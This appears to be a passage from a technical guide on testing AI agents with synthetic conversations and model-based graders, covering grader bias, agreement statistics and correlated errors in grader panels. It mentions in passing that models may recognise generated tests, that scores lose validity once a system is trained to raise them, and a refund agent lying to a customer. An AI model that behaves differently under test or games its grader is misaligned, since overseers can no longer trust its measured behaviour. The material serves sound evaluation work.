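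Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom, both from 2025, generate whole conversations. With Petri, a person writes a short instruction about what to investigate, one model plays the user and simulates any software tools, and another scores the transcript. Bloom starts with a description of a single behaviour. A model works out what that behaviour would look like, invents scenarios that might provoke it and holds the conversations. A model-based grader then scores how strongly the behaviour appears.

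On 40 transcripts, Anthropic found a high rank correlation, 0.86, between human scores and those of Bloom's grader when the grader was Claude Opus 4.1. With so few transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The correlation also doesn't measure how often the grader would raise a false alarm among thousands of ordinary conversations, where bad behaviour is rare.

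The scores from either tool apply only to the scenarios it generated. Scenarios generated from one description tend to resemble each other, so the design effect applies here too, and a model may recognise a generated scenario as a test. Like other machine-generated inputs, these conversations are therefore better for finding bad behaviour than for estimating how common it is. A single transcript in which the refund agent lies to a customer is worth investigating, even if the customer was artificial.

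### Synthetic and real agent runs

A team that wants to estimate a failure rate from synthetic conversations needs to know how much those conversations differ from real ones. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of measurements for this, covering three properties. *Validity* is the share of synthetic tasks whose reference answer does what the user asked. *Fidelity* is how closely the synthetic data resemble the real data, for example in the order in which an agent uses its tools. *Diversity* is how much the tasks differ from one another. *SynAE* appears to be a fuller version of *ESDAE*, a framework with a nearly identical abstract.

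Perhaps the best test of a synthetic set's fidelity is whether agents do equally well on it and on the original. Wang and colleagues ran three small agents on 225 conversations about tourist attractions and on two synthetic versions of them. The same 9-billion-parameter model generated both versions, changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| | Original conversations | Synthetic, low temperature | Synthetic, higher temperature |
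|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent 2 | 64% | 56% | 32% |
| Agent 3 | 96% | 64% | 30% |

A team that had only the last column would think that agent 3 fails in 70% of conversations, when it fails in 4% of the originals. The team would also rank agent 3 slightly below agent 2. Some of these apparent failures may come from bad reference answers, since a model-based grader judged only about 76% of the outputs in the low-temperature set valid and 82% in the other set. But the agents did worse on the set with more valid outputs, so bad reference answers alone can't explain the results.

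Wang and colleagues had no production traces, so they took the originals from a public benchmark. They also used a small model to generate the data. Generated data could differ more from real customers' data, and a better model might reduce the differences. In another of their experiments, GPT-4o-mini produced data with much higher fidelity than two smaller models did.

Synthetic text can also look more realistic but be a worse test. When the researchers gave a model five real conversations to imitate instead of none, the overlap in vocabulary with the real data rose from 0.39 to 0.68, but the average gap between the agents' scores on real and synthetic tasks grew from 3 percentage points to between 12 and 14.

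Simple edits to real conversations can make them invalid. To add variety, the researchers replaced words such as "art" with "sporting" in users' requests. The assistant would then answer a request for sporting attractions by asking whether the user preferred museums or concerts. Validity fell from 100% to 82%, while new conversations written by GPT-4o-mini scored 99%.

These comparisons need little human work. To check the grader, the researchers had people annotate 100 synthetic samples, and the grader agreed with the annotators fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61). They estimate model fees would be under $5 per dataset with GPT-5.4-mini. But the comparisons require some real conversations, which a team may not have before launch.

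### Where large sets are worth having

Generated tests are most useful for combinations that real traffic rarely contains. Suppose that 5% of returns involve a gift card, 5% a split payment and 5% a discount code, independently of each other. Then one return in 8,000 involves all three, and a team would need about 400,000 real returns to see 50 such cases. A program can generate 50 in seconds. If the agent gets the refund wrong in half of them, the team has found a real fault and can use past orders to work out how many customers it affects.

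Large sets are also good for comparing two versions of an agent. The team can send the same 10,000 generated requests to the old and new versions and compare the refunds they pay, without specifying expected results. If 60 refunds differ, a person can read those cases in two hours and decide which version was right. The agent may not behave identically on every run, so the team should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ in 50 cases, the new version has probably changed very little. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, but it doesn't treat the old answers as correct, so fixing such a mistake later won't make a test fail.

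A third use is in new areas, where there is no traffic to replay. Suppose the shop plans to start renting out tents. A model could write 500 imaginary customer conversations, including one with a customer who returns a tent two days late with a broken pole that was already cracked when they rented it. The rental policy may not cover who pays for the pole. Somebody who reads 50 of these conversations will probably find several such gaps, and can settle them before a real customer asks. The other 450 become useful for testing the agent once the policy covers these cases.

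## Comparisons of model-based graders with human judges

Reading 10,000 generated conversations takes a person hundreds of hours, so teams usually have a model grade most of them. Researchers have compared such graders with human judges since 2023, and the results depend heavily on the task.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential comparison in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes, and people agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality, as two versions of the same agent usually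 are, to nearly 100% when one was far better.

The same paper listed several weaknesses that researchers have measured since. *Position bias* means favouring an answer because of where it appears. GPT-4 changed its verdict in 35% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers. *Length bias* means favouring longer answers. When the researchers padded answers by repeating a list in other words, two other models of the time preferred the padded version in 91% of tests, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Graders also accepted wrong answers to maths problems that they could solve themselves, and they may have preferred their own writing.

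### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which some of the earlier studies reported, corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, take the earlier grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10,000 refund conversations of which 100 are bad:

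| | Person says bad | Person says good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Grader passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader and the person agree on 9,495 conversations, or 95%. The grader passes 94.15% of conversations and the person passes 99%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 93.2% of conversations (0.9415 × 0.99) and both flag another 0.06%. Chance agreement is therefore about 93.3%, and kappa is (0.9495 − 0.9327)/(1 − 0.9327), or 0.25. A grader that passed everything would agree with the person 99% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

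Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. If half the conversations were bad, the same grader would have a kappa of 0.85. A grader can therefore have a high kappa on a balanced benchmark and a low one on a reliable agent's traffic. Sensitivity and specificity change less between the two, as long as the bad outputs are of similar kinds.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models as graders and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They reused existing human labels from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons by experts. JudgeBench supplied 350 items, such as maths and coding problems, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. These are the results for six of the graders:

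| Grader | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers, MT-Bench | The same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 12% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 8% | 25% |
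| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 19% | 37% |

On MT-Bench, the graders matched human judgments exactly 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that exact-match percentages badly overstate how well graders discriminate.

Chance can't explain the whole gap between the paper's 85% agreement and its kappa of about 0.48. An MT-Bench verdict can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and the paper puts chance agreement at about a third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The reported kappa is likely lower because exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties included, which is very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues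 measured for GPT-4 when they counted ties. So of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, about 20 probably come from ties and 17 from chance.

People do no better on MT-Bench. With ties included, two people agreed on 63% of the 2023 comparisons, a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. This may be why MT-Bench hardly separates the 21 graders, whereas their kappas on JudgeBench range from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Adjacent graders in the MT-Bench ranking are only 0.6 points of kappa apart on average, so a team that chose its grader by that ranking would often be relying on tiny differences.

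The best JudgeBench results suggest that model-based graders can do well on tasks with a definite answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels on about 96% of items, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers switched off or limited most models' built-in reasoning, so some of these graders may do better in normal use. But even a 4% error rate would be high for grading the refund agent, because only 1% of its conversations are bad.

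### Position and length bias

Repeatability is a poor test of a grader's quality, because a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most repeatable verdicts on MT-Bench, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1, but they also had the strongest position bias of all 21 graders.

Swapping the order of the answers is a better test, and it needs no human labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest running every comparison in both orders and declaring a winner only if the two verdicts agree. This doubles the model fees and produces more ties. The order matters when a team compares two versions of its agent side by side, but not when the grader scores one conversation at a time.

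Length bias seems to have fallen a lot. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. However, they used one set of grading instructions, and ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, which could hide a small preference for longer text.

Studies that deliberately change text length still find that it affects model judgements. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added harmless padding to answers. Its measure of length bias was 0.55 for a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and still about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Swapping the answers also changed 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had four small open models judge how relevant a passage was to a search query. Summarising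 a passage without changing its meaning consistently lowered its score.

A simple way to check the refund agent's grader is to take 50 conversations that people have already judged, add a polite but empty paragraph to each of the agent's replies, and run the grader on them again. If many of its verdicts change, the grader is responding to length or tone.

### How agreement varies by task

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models from 2024 and 2025 to score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each student and model scored every item on three scales, producing 5,400 human ratings. The table shows the agreement between the models' and the students' average scores, measured by intraclass correlation. This is like an ordinary correlation, except that it also falls when one group scores consistently higher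 than the other.

| What they scored | Scale 0–5 | Scale 0–10 | Scale 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Moral choices | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Toxicity of a statement | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Quality of a summary | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Truthfulness of an answer | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Quality of a chatbot's answer | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| All 150 items | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

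The models did well where the text contains most of the evidence, but badly on open-ended quality and on truthfulness, where a grader may need information that isn't in the answer. The figure for all 150 items doesn't show these differences. Averaging the models' scores also helps, since single models had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.82 with people across all the items on the 0–5 scale.

The toxicity result is relevant to safety grading, but it rests on 25 statements and concerns offensive text, not harmful actions. Health advice is closer to what a deployed system might get wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive graders in September 2026. One task was to decide whether chatbot replies to health questions met particular criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human verdicts 70% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 80% and DeepSeek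 V4.1 Flash 76%. With error rates of 20% to 30%, these graders could help sort replies for review, but they are far too inaccurate to show that harmful advice is rare.

Some of the other results were worse than they looked. On one set of ratings of assistants' replies, the graders gave exactly the same score as people in 39% to 55% of cases. Giving every reply the same scores would have matched people in 60%. On long answers to everyday questions, the graders matched people in 65% to 72% of cases, but a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer would have matched them in 68%. Comparing a grader with a rule that ignores the output takes a few minutes and can show that a high agreement rate means little.

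### Replacing a reviewer in German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model-based grader could replace one of a team's reviewers, using long answers to German law exam questions. The researchers selected 45 answers to 15 questions, with one answer to each question from a person working alone, one from a person using AI, and one from a model. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and the question's author also graded it, for a total of 180 reviews.

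The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, received a reference solution and a marking scheme with ten criteria. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its agreement with the reviewers on whether an answer passed had a kappa of 0.60. On average it was as strict as the reviewers, but its score for a given answer was typically about 11 points out of 100 away from their average.

The replacement test leaves out one reviewer at a time and compares how well the grader and the missing reviewer each agree with the rest. The grader matches a reviewer if it agrees about as well as that reviewer did, with some allowance in the grader's favour, and it passes the test if it matches at least half of the reviewers. On answers that people had written, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched three of the five reviewers and so passed, while four other graders failed.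 On model-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini matched none of the five, and the other graders also did worse than on human-written ones.

This evidence is weak because it comes from only five reviewers. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of three in five is 15% to 95%. There were also only 15 model-written answers, or about nine per reviewer, so a result in the grader's favour was unlikely. But the correlation with reviewers was also lower on model-written answers, 0.64 compared with 0.76, so the difference may be real. That would be a problem for a team testing an AI system, since all the outputs it grades are model-written. A grader that does well on students' essays or human support staff's emails needs a separate check on the agent's own replies.

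### Lenient and strict graders

The four small models that judged search passages had a strong *leniency bias*, meaning that they gave higher scores than people would. On a four-level scale, they scored between 45% and 67% of passages above the human label and 5% to 12% below it. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score, and more often called it slightly or moderately relevant. Their agreement with people was also low, with kappas between 0.09 and 0.24.

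When the models had to answer yes or no, they assigned their answers a probability above 95% on average, whether the answers were right or wrong. A team using such a model therefore couldn't find such mistakes by having people review only the low-confidence verdicts.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the opposite bias, with all three graders scoring lower on average than people did on six of the seven sets of ratings. The largest difference was on essays by people learning English. People put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while each grader put at most about 4% there. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good an essay must be to get a 4. They did not test this by giving the graders example essays.

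Whether a grader is too lenient or too strict thus depends on the model, the task and the instructions. A strict grader of refund conversations has low specificity and gives people more false alarms to read. A lenient one has low sensitivity and passes bad conversations, which people will miss unless they also read a sample of what it passed. If the team has such a sample, it can correct the estimated failure rate, as described earlier.

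### Changing the grader's instructions and information

A stricter rubric can remove one fault and introduce another. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied graders that overrate answers with citations. They added source labels and similar decoration to one answer in each of 200 pairs with the same content. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 86% of the time, and two other recent graders did so about half the time. A grader might give the same undeserved credit to a refund agent that writes "according to section 4.2 of our policy".

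In a set of pairs where the answer decorated with citations was slightly less specific, GPT-5.5 chose that answer 50.5% of the time. Stronger instructions to ignore citations reduced this to zero. With these instructions, the graders were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, but they began to declare ties where one answer had better reasoning. Two annotators checked 100 of these pairs and agreed that the undecorated answer was better in 91, so many of the ties were errors.

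Zhao and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two model calls. The first rewrote both answers without citations but kept their reasoning, and the second compared the rewritten versions. This method identified the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases. It requires an extra model call per comparison, and the rewriting could remove something important if the team also wants to assess the citations.

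In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, giving the grader all of a rubric's criteria at once, instead of one at a time, reduced model fees by 18% to 45%. This didn't change their main conclusions about the graders, and neither did using more reasoning or more expensive models from the same companies.

Reference answers greatly reduced GPT-4's grading errors in an early experiment by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 had accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 tests. This fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was given its own solution from a separate session as a reference. The separate session helped because the wrong answer could not mislead the model while it solved the problem. Since the grader relies on its own solution, the method should work only for problems that it can solve.

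Tools can give a grader facts that it can't get by reasoning. Suppose four in five of the refund grader's false alarms arise because it can't tell whether the money was sent. Access to the payments database would then cut its false alarms from 495 to 99, raising its specificity from 95% to 99% and its kappa from 0.25 to 0.62. The four-in-five figure is invented, but a team can estimate its own by reading 50 false alarms and noting what information the grader lacked.

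The choice of scale has a smaller effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 0–5 scale gave the highest overall agreement, at 0.85, and the 0–10 scale the lowest, at 0.81. The order varied by task, and the 0–10 scale was best for chatbot answers. With 25 items per task, these differences are weak grounds for changing a scale that already works, though they are a good reason not to compare scores from different scales.

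Rating scales with fewer levels usually give a higher kappa, partly because there are fewer ways to disagree. The models that judged search passages had kappas of 0.16 to 0.42 when they answered yes or no, compared with at most 0.24 on four levels. But when Yu and colleagues converted the four-level scores to yes or no afterwards, counting only the top two levels as relevant, there was less over-rating than when the models were asked for a yes or no directly. A team could similarly ask whether a refund conversation followed the policy "fully", "mostly", "partly" or "not at all", and then choose the cut-off that best matches its human labels.

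### Newer graders and newer answers

A newer release of a model isn't reliably a better grader. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets and found no clear improvement from any release to the next. Among Qwen3 models, the only clear gain was between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. No grader was best on every dataset. The best grader on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons was right 90% of the time. A different model did best on ordinary users' preferences, where it scored 74%.

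Companies also train smaller models to grade, and these can go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem, using answers from older, weaker models. When these graders judged answers from newer, stronger models, their accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the training method. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem could affect any team that trains a grader on its agent's conversations and then upgrades the agent. A grader's score also becomes less valid once a system is trained to raise it, because the score can then rise even if the behaviour it is meant to measure does not improve.

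### Human disagreement as a limit

All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Suppose that every comparison on MT-Bench has a right answer, and that each person independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.81,

which gives an e of about 0.11. Even a perfect grader would then agree with a single person only 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% would mean that it was right in about 94% of cases. This estimate is too favourable if graders and people make the same mistakes, for example because both like confident answers. On questions of taste, there may be no right answer at all.

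Voters in that study were often unsure of their choices. When they disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. They called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably noticed a mistake in their own judgment, while others may just have found the explanation persuasive. A team that shows reviewers the grader's verdict before they decide could therefore get higher agreement without better labels.

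Experts also disagree with one another. In the German law study, the three reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by an average of 24 points out of 100. In an earlier German study by Hufeld, 23 people graded 15 exams on an 18-point scale, and only 42% of grades were within one point of the average for that exam. These disagreements make a grader that is 11 points out of 100 away from the reviewers' average look much better.

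Measuring agreement between people shows how much room a grader has to improve. For one set of preferences between answers, Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between people and 0.75 for the best grader, so the grader could be much better. For answers to technical questions, kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.62 for the best grader. A better grader might not score higher on that second dataset, and clearer labelling instructions would probably be more useful.

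The way researchers combine human ratings can change the result. In the English essays, 47% of the average human scores fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these scores up, which made one classifier look almost half a level too strict. When the same scores are rounded down, the classifier does not look too strict at all.

Human mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 refund conversations, 10 of them bad, and wrongly fails one good conversation in 100. The reviewer will report about 20 bad conversations, twice the true number. A second person could reread those 20 in 40 minutes, compared with 33 hours for the first reading, and would probably catch most of the false alarms. Finding bad conversations that the first reviewer passed would take much longer, because they could be anywhere among the other 980.

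## Whether several graders make independent errors

Many teams have several models judge each output and take the majority verdict, so that the other models can outvote one that makes a mistake. This helps less when the models are often wrong about the same outputs.

### The jury argument

The case for such a panel comes from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that every voter is right more than half the time and that voters make independent errors, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold and the voters are equally accurate, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

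With three graders that are each wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If e is 20%, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With nine such graders, it is wrong only 2% of the time.

The second premise fails if some cases are hard for every grader. Suppose a fifth of refund conversations involve gift cards, and each grader judges 30% of those correctly and 90% of the rest. Each grader is then right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine graders would be right 97% of the time if their errors were independent. But the majority would be wrong about most gift-card conversations, so the vote would be right only 82% of the time. Adding more graders would eventually lower this to 80%, because a large enough panel would get every gift-card conversation wrong.

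### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers had the same hope for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of that hope. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a carefully checked reference version.

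Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student's program checked for only one of these angles.

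Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, on too small a problem and with too few tests. They cited their own later study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A NASA study of 20 programs did test independence and also found that failures were not independent.

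Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Both experiments used a million inputs:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
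| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A majority of three student programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million instead of about one. Among the agents' programs, one program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all failures, while the others failed 173 times on average. Much of the benefit of voting therefore came from outvoting that one program. Most of the shared failures came from programs that computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. When two programs in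 a group of three had this fault, the third couldn't outvote them.

Varying the model helps more than varying the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Mixing prompts made almost no difference. The best pair of models solved 97% of problems by voting, while the stronger of the two solved 98% alone. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and teams often add tests for these cases.

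### Nine graders, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far nine models from seven families share errors when they act as graders. The main task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and counted the most common human label as correct.

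On the first dataset, MNLI, each grader was right between 64% and 72% of the time, so the first premise of the jury argument held. The second did not. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391, and by the design-effect formula the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Five graders were already worth 1.96, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

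| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single grader | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine graders gave the same verdict on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have agreed on a wrong verdict.

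Kohli's figures for independent errors allow for some items being harder than others, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI, but the measure would miss items that are easy for people and hard for models, as the gift-card conversations could be. Some of the graders' errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity isn't the main cause either.

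Rewording the instructions barely changed the result. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate graders more weight, or estimating each one's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap to independence. People share errors too, but less than these graders do. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

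Choosing graders from different companies reduces the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When a panel beats a single grader

Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large grader on six datasets. According to Kohli, they compared the panels with the average single grader, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. Kohli's nine graders averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat the average by 4.5 points but only matched the best grader. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which grader is best. Identifying the best grader requires human labels, and it can change with the task. Qwen3-32B was the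 best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI.

A panel can also beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three different prompts, to check whether each of 12,726 product descriptions supported a claim such as "the colour is silver". The correlation between errors was 0.53 for the same model with different prompts and 0.34 for models from different families, so the 21 graders were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 95.2% of the time and the best single grader 92.1%. Panels of three graders averaged 91.8% with three models and one prompt each, and 89.9% with one model and three prompts.

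The panel's lead is less certain than it looks, because the panel helped to produce the reference labels. A model generated each description along with an intended label. When the panel agreed with that label, as it did in 88.9% of cases, the researchers accepted the label without review. An expert decided the other 1,416 cases and audited 400 of the accepted labels, disagreeing with 12. Allowing for such errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single grader's score would also change, by an unknown amount.

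The reliability of a unanimous verdict also depends heavily on the task. The audit's expert found no errors in 100 unanimous cases, which implies an error rate of at most about 3% by the rule of three. On Kohli's language-inference items, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### Thirty-two graders and three ways to count them

Using more and newer graders gives similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on Kohli's three language-inference tasks and had a second panel of 32 judge whether 1,000 online comments were toxic. They found that a panel's effective size depends on what it is used for.

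Suppose 60% of customers would call a reply polite, 30% neutral and 10% rude. If "polite" is the correct answer, the first measure treats "neutral" and "rude" as equally wrong and gives the number of independent right-or-wrong votes the panel is worth. The second gives the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would match the customers' percentages as closely as the graders' labels do. The third gives the number of people whose labels would vary in as many different ways as the graders' do.

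| What the measure compares | Language inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verdicts | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Shares of people choosing each label | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Variety of departures from people's labels | 4.2 to 6.5 | 2.8 |

The third number is larger because graders can differ from people's labels in many ways and still be far from them on average. The first measure suits a team that wants correct verdicts. The second is more relevant to a question of taste, such as how many customers would find a reply rude. It implies that asking four people could be more informative than asking 32 models.

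Choosing members for their differences helped somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate graders, then replaced up to two members. The best replacements ranked only between 15th and 32nd for individual accuracy, but they made different mistakes. The third measure rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers used the same 1,000 items to choose among thousands of panels and to score them, so some of the gain in accuracy, which was at most 11 items, may be luck.

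### From short texts to agents

These experiments used short texts with a few fixed answers, whereas a grader of the refund agent may have to read a long conversation, several tool calls and a policy. The panel's effective size could therefore be larger or smaller. Clear written criteria might remove some shared mistakes, but if the transcript doesn't show whether the payment went through, all nine graders lack the same fact and may well make the same guess. Since panels were worth 1.7 to 2.7 independent votes in tasks as different as toxicity and product descriptions, the team can reasonably assume two or three until it has measured its own.

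Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 items, which would take a person under seven hours to label at two minutes each. A team whose system rarely fails also needs a set of known bad conversations, because in a random sample of 200 the graders' errors would nearly all be false alarms.

If two graders each miss a fraction e of the bad conversations and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

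e² + r · e(1 − e).

If two graders each miss 10% of the bad conversations (e = 10%) and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of them. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.39, both miss 4.5%. Adding a second grader that can raise a flag on its own therefore cuts the misses from 10% to 4.5%, which may be worth the model fees, but the team can't claim a 1% miss rate.

Multiplying graders' individual miss rates can't establish that their combined miss rate is very low. If two graders each miss one bad conversation in 1,000, independence would imply that both miss the same conversation one time in a million, but checking this would take about three million bad conversations. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming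 independence at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

### Models that grade their own output

A model that grades its own output may favour it for two reasons. It may give higher scores to its own style, as Zheng and colleagues suspected of graders in 2023. It may also repeat the mistake it made when producing the output, and so mark a wrong answer as correct.

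There is good evidence that models share mistakes. Kohli cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, programs from the same model failed on the same inputs more often than programs from different models. If a model misunderstands a problem in the same way when solving it and when grading the solution, it will probably approve its own wrong answer.

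Bias towards a grader's own model family is harder to find in the results so far. In the biology example from Fiedler's 2026 paper, Gemma 4 31B scored a smaller Gemma model only 1.2 percentage points higher than Mistral Large did. That gap is weak evidence of a preference, and both graders scored the model much too low.

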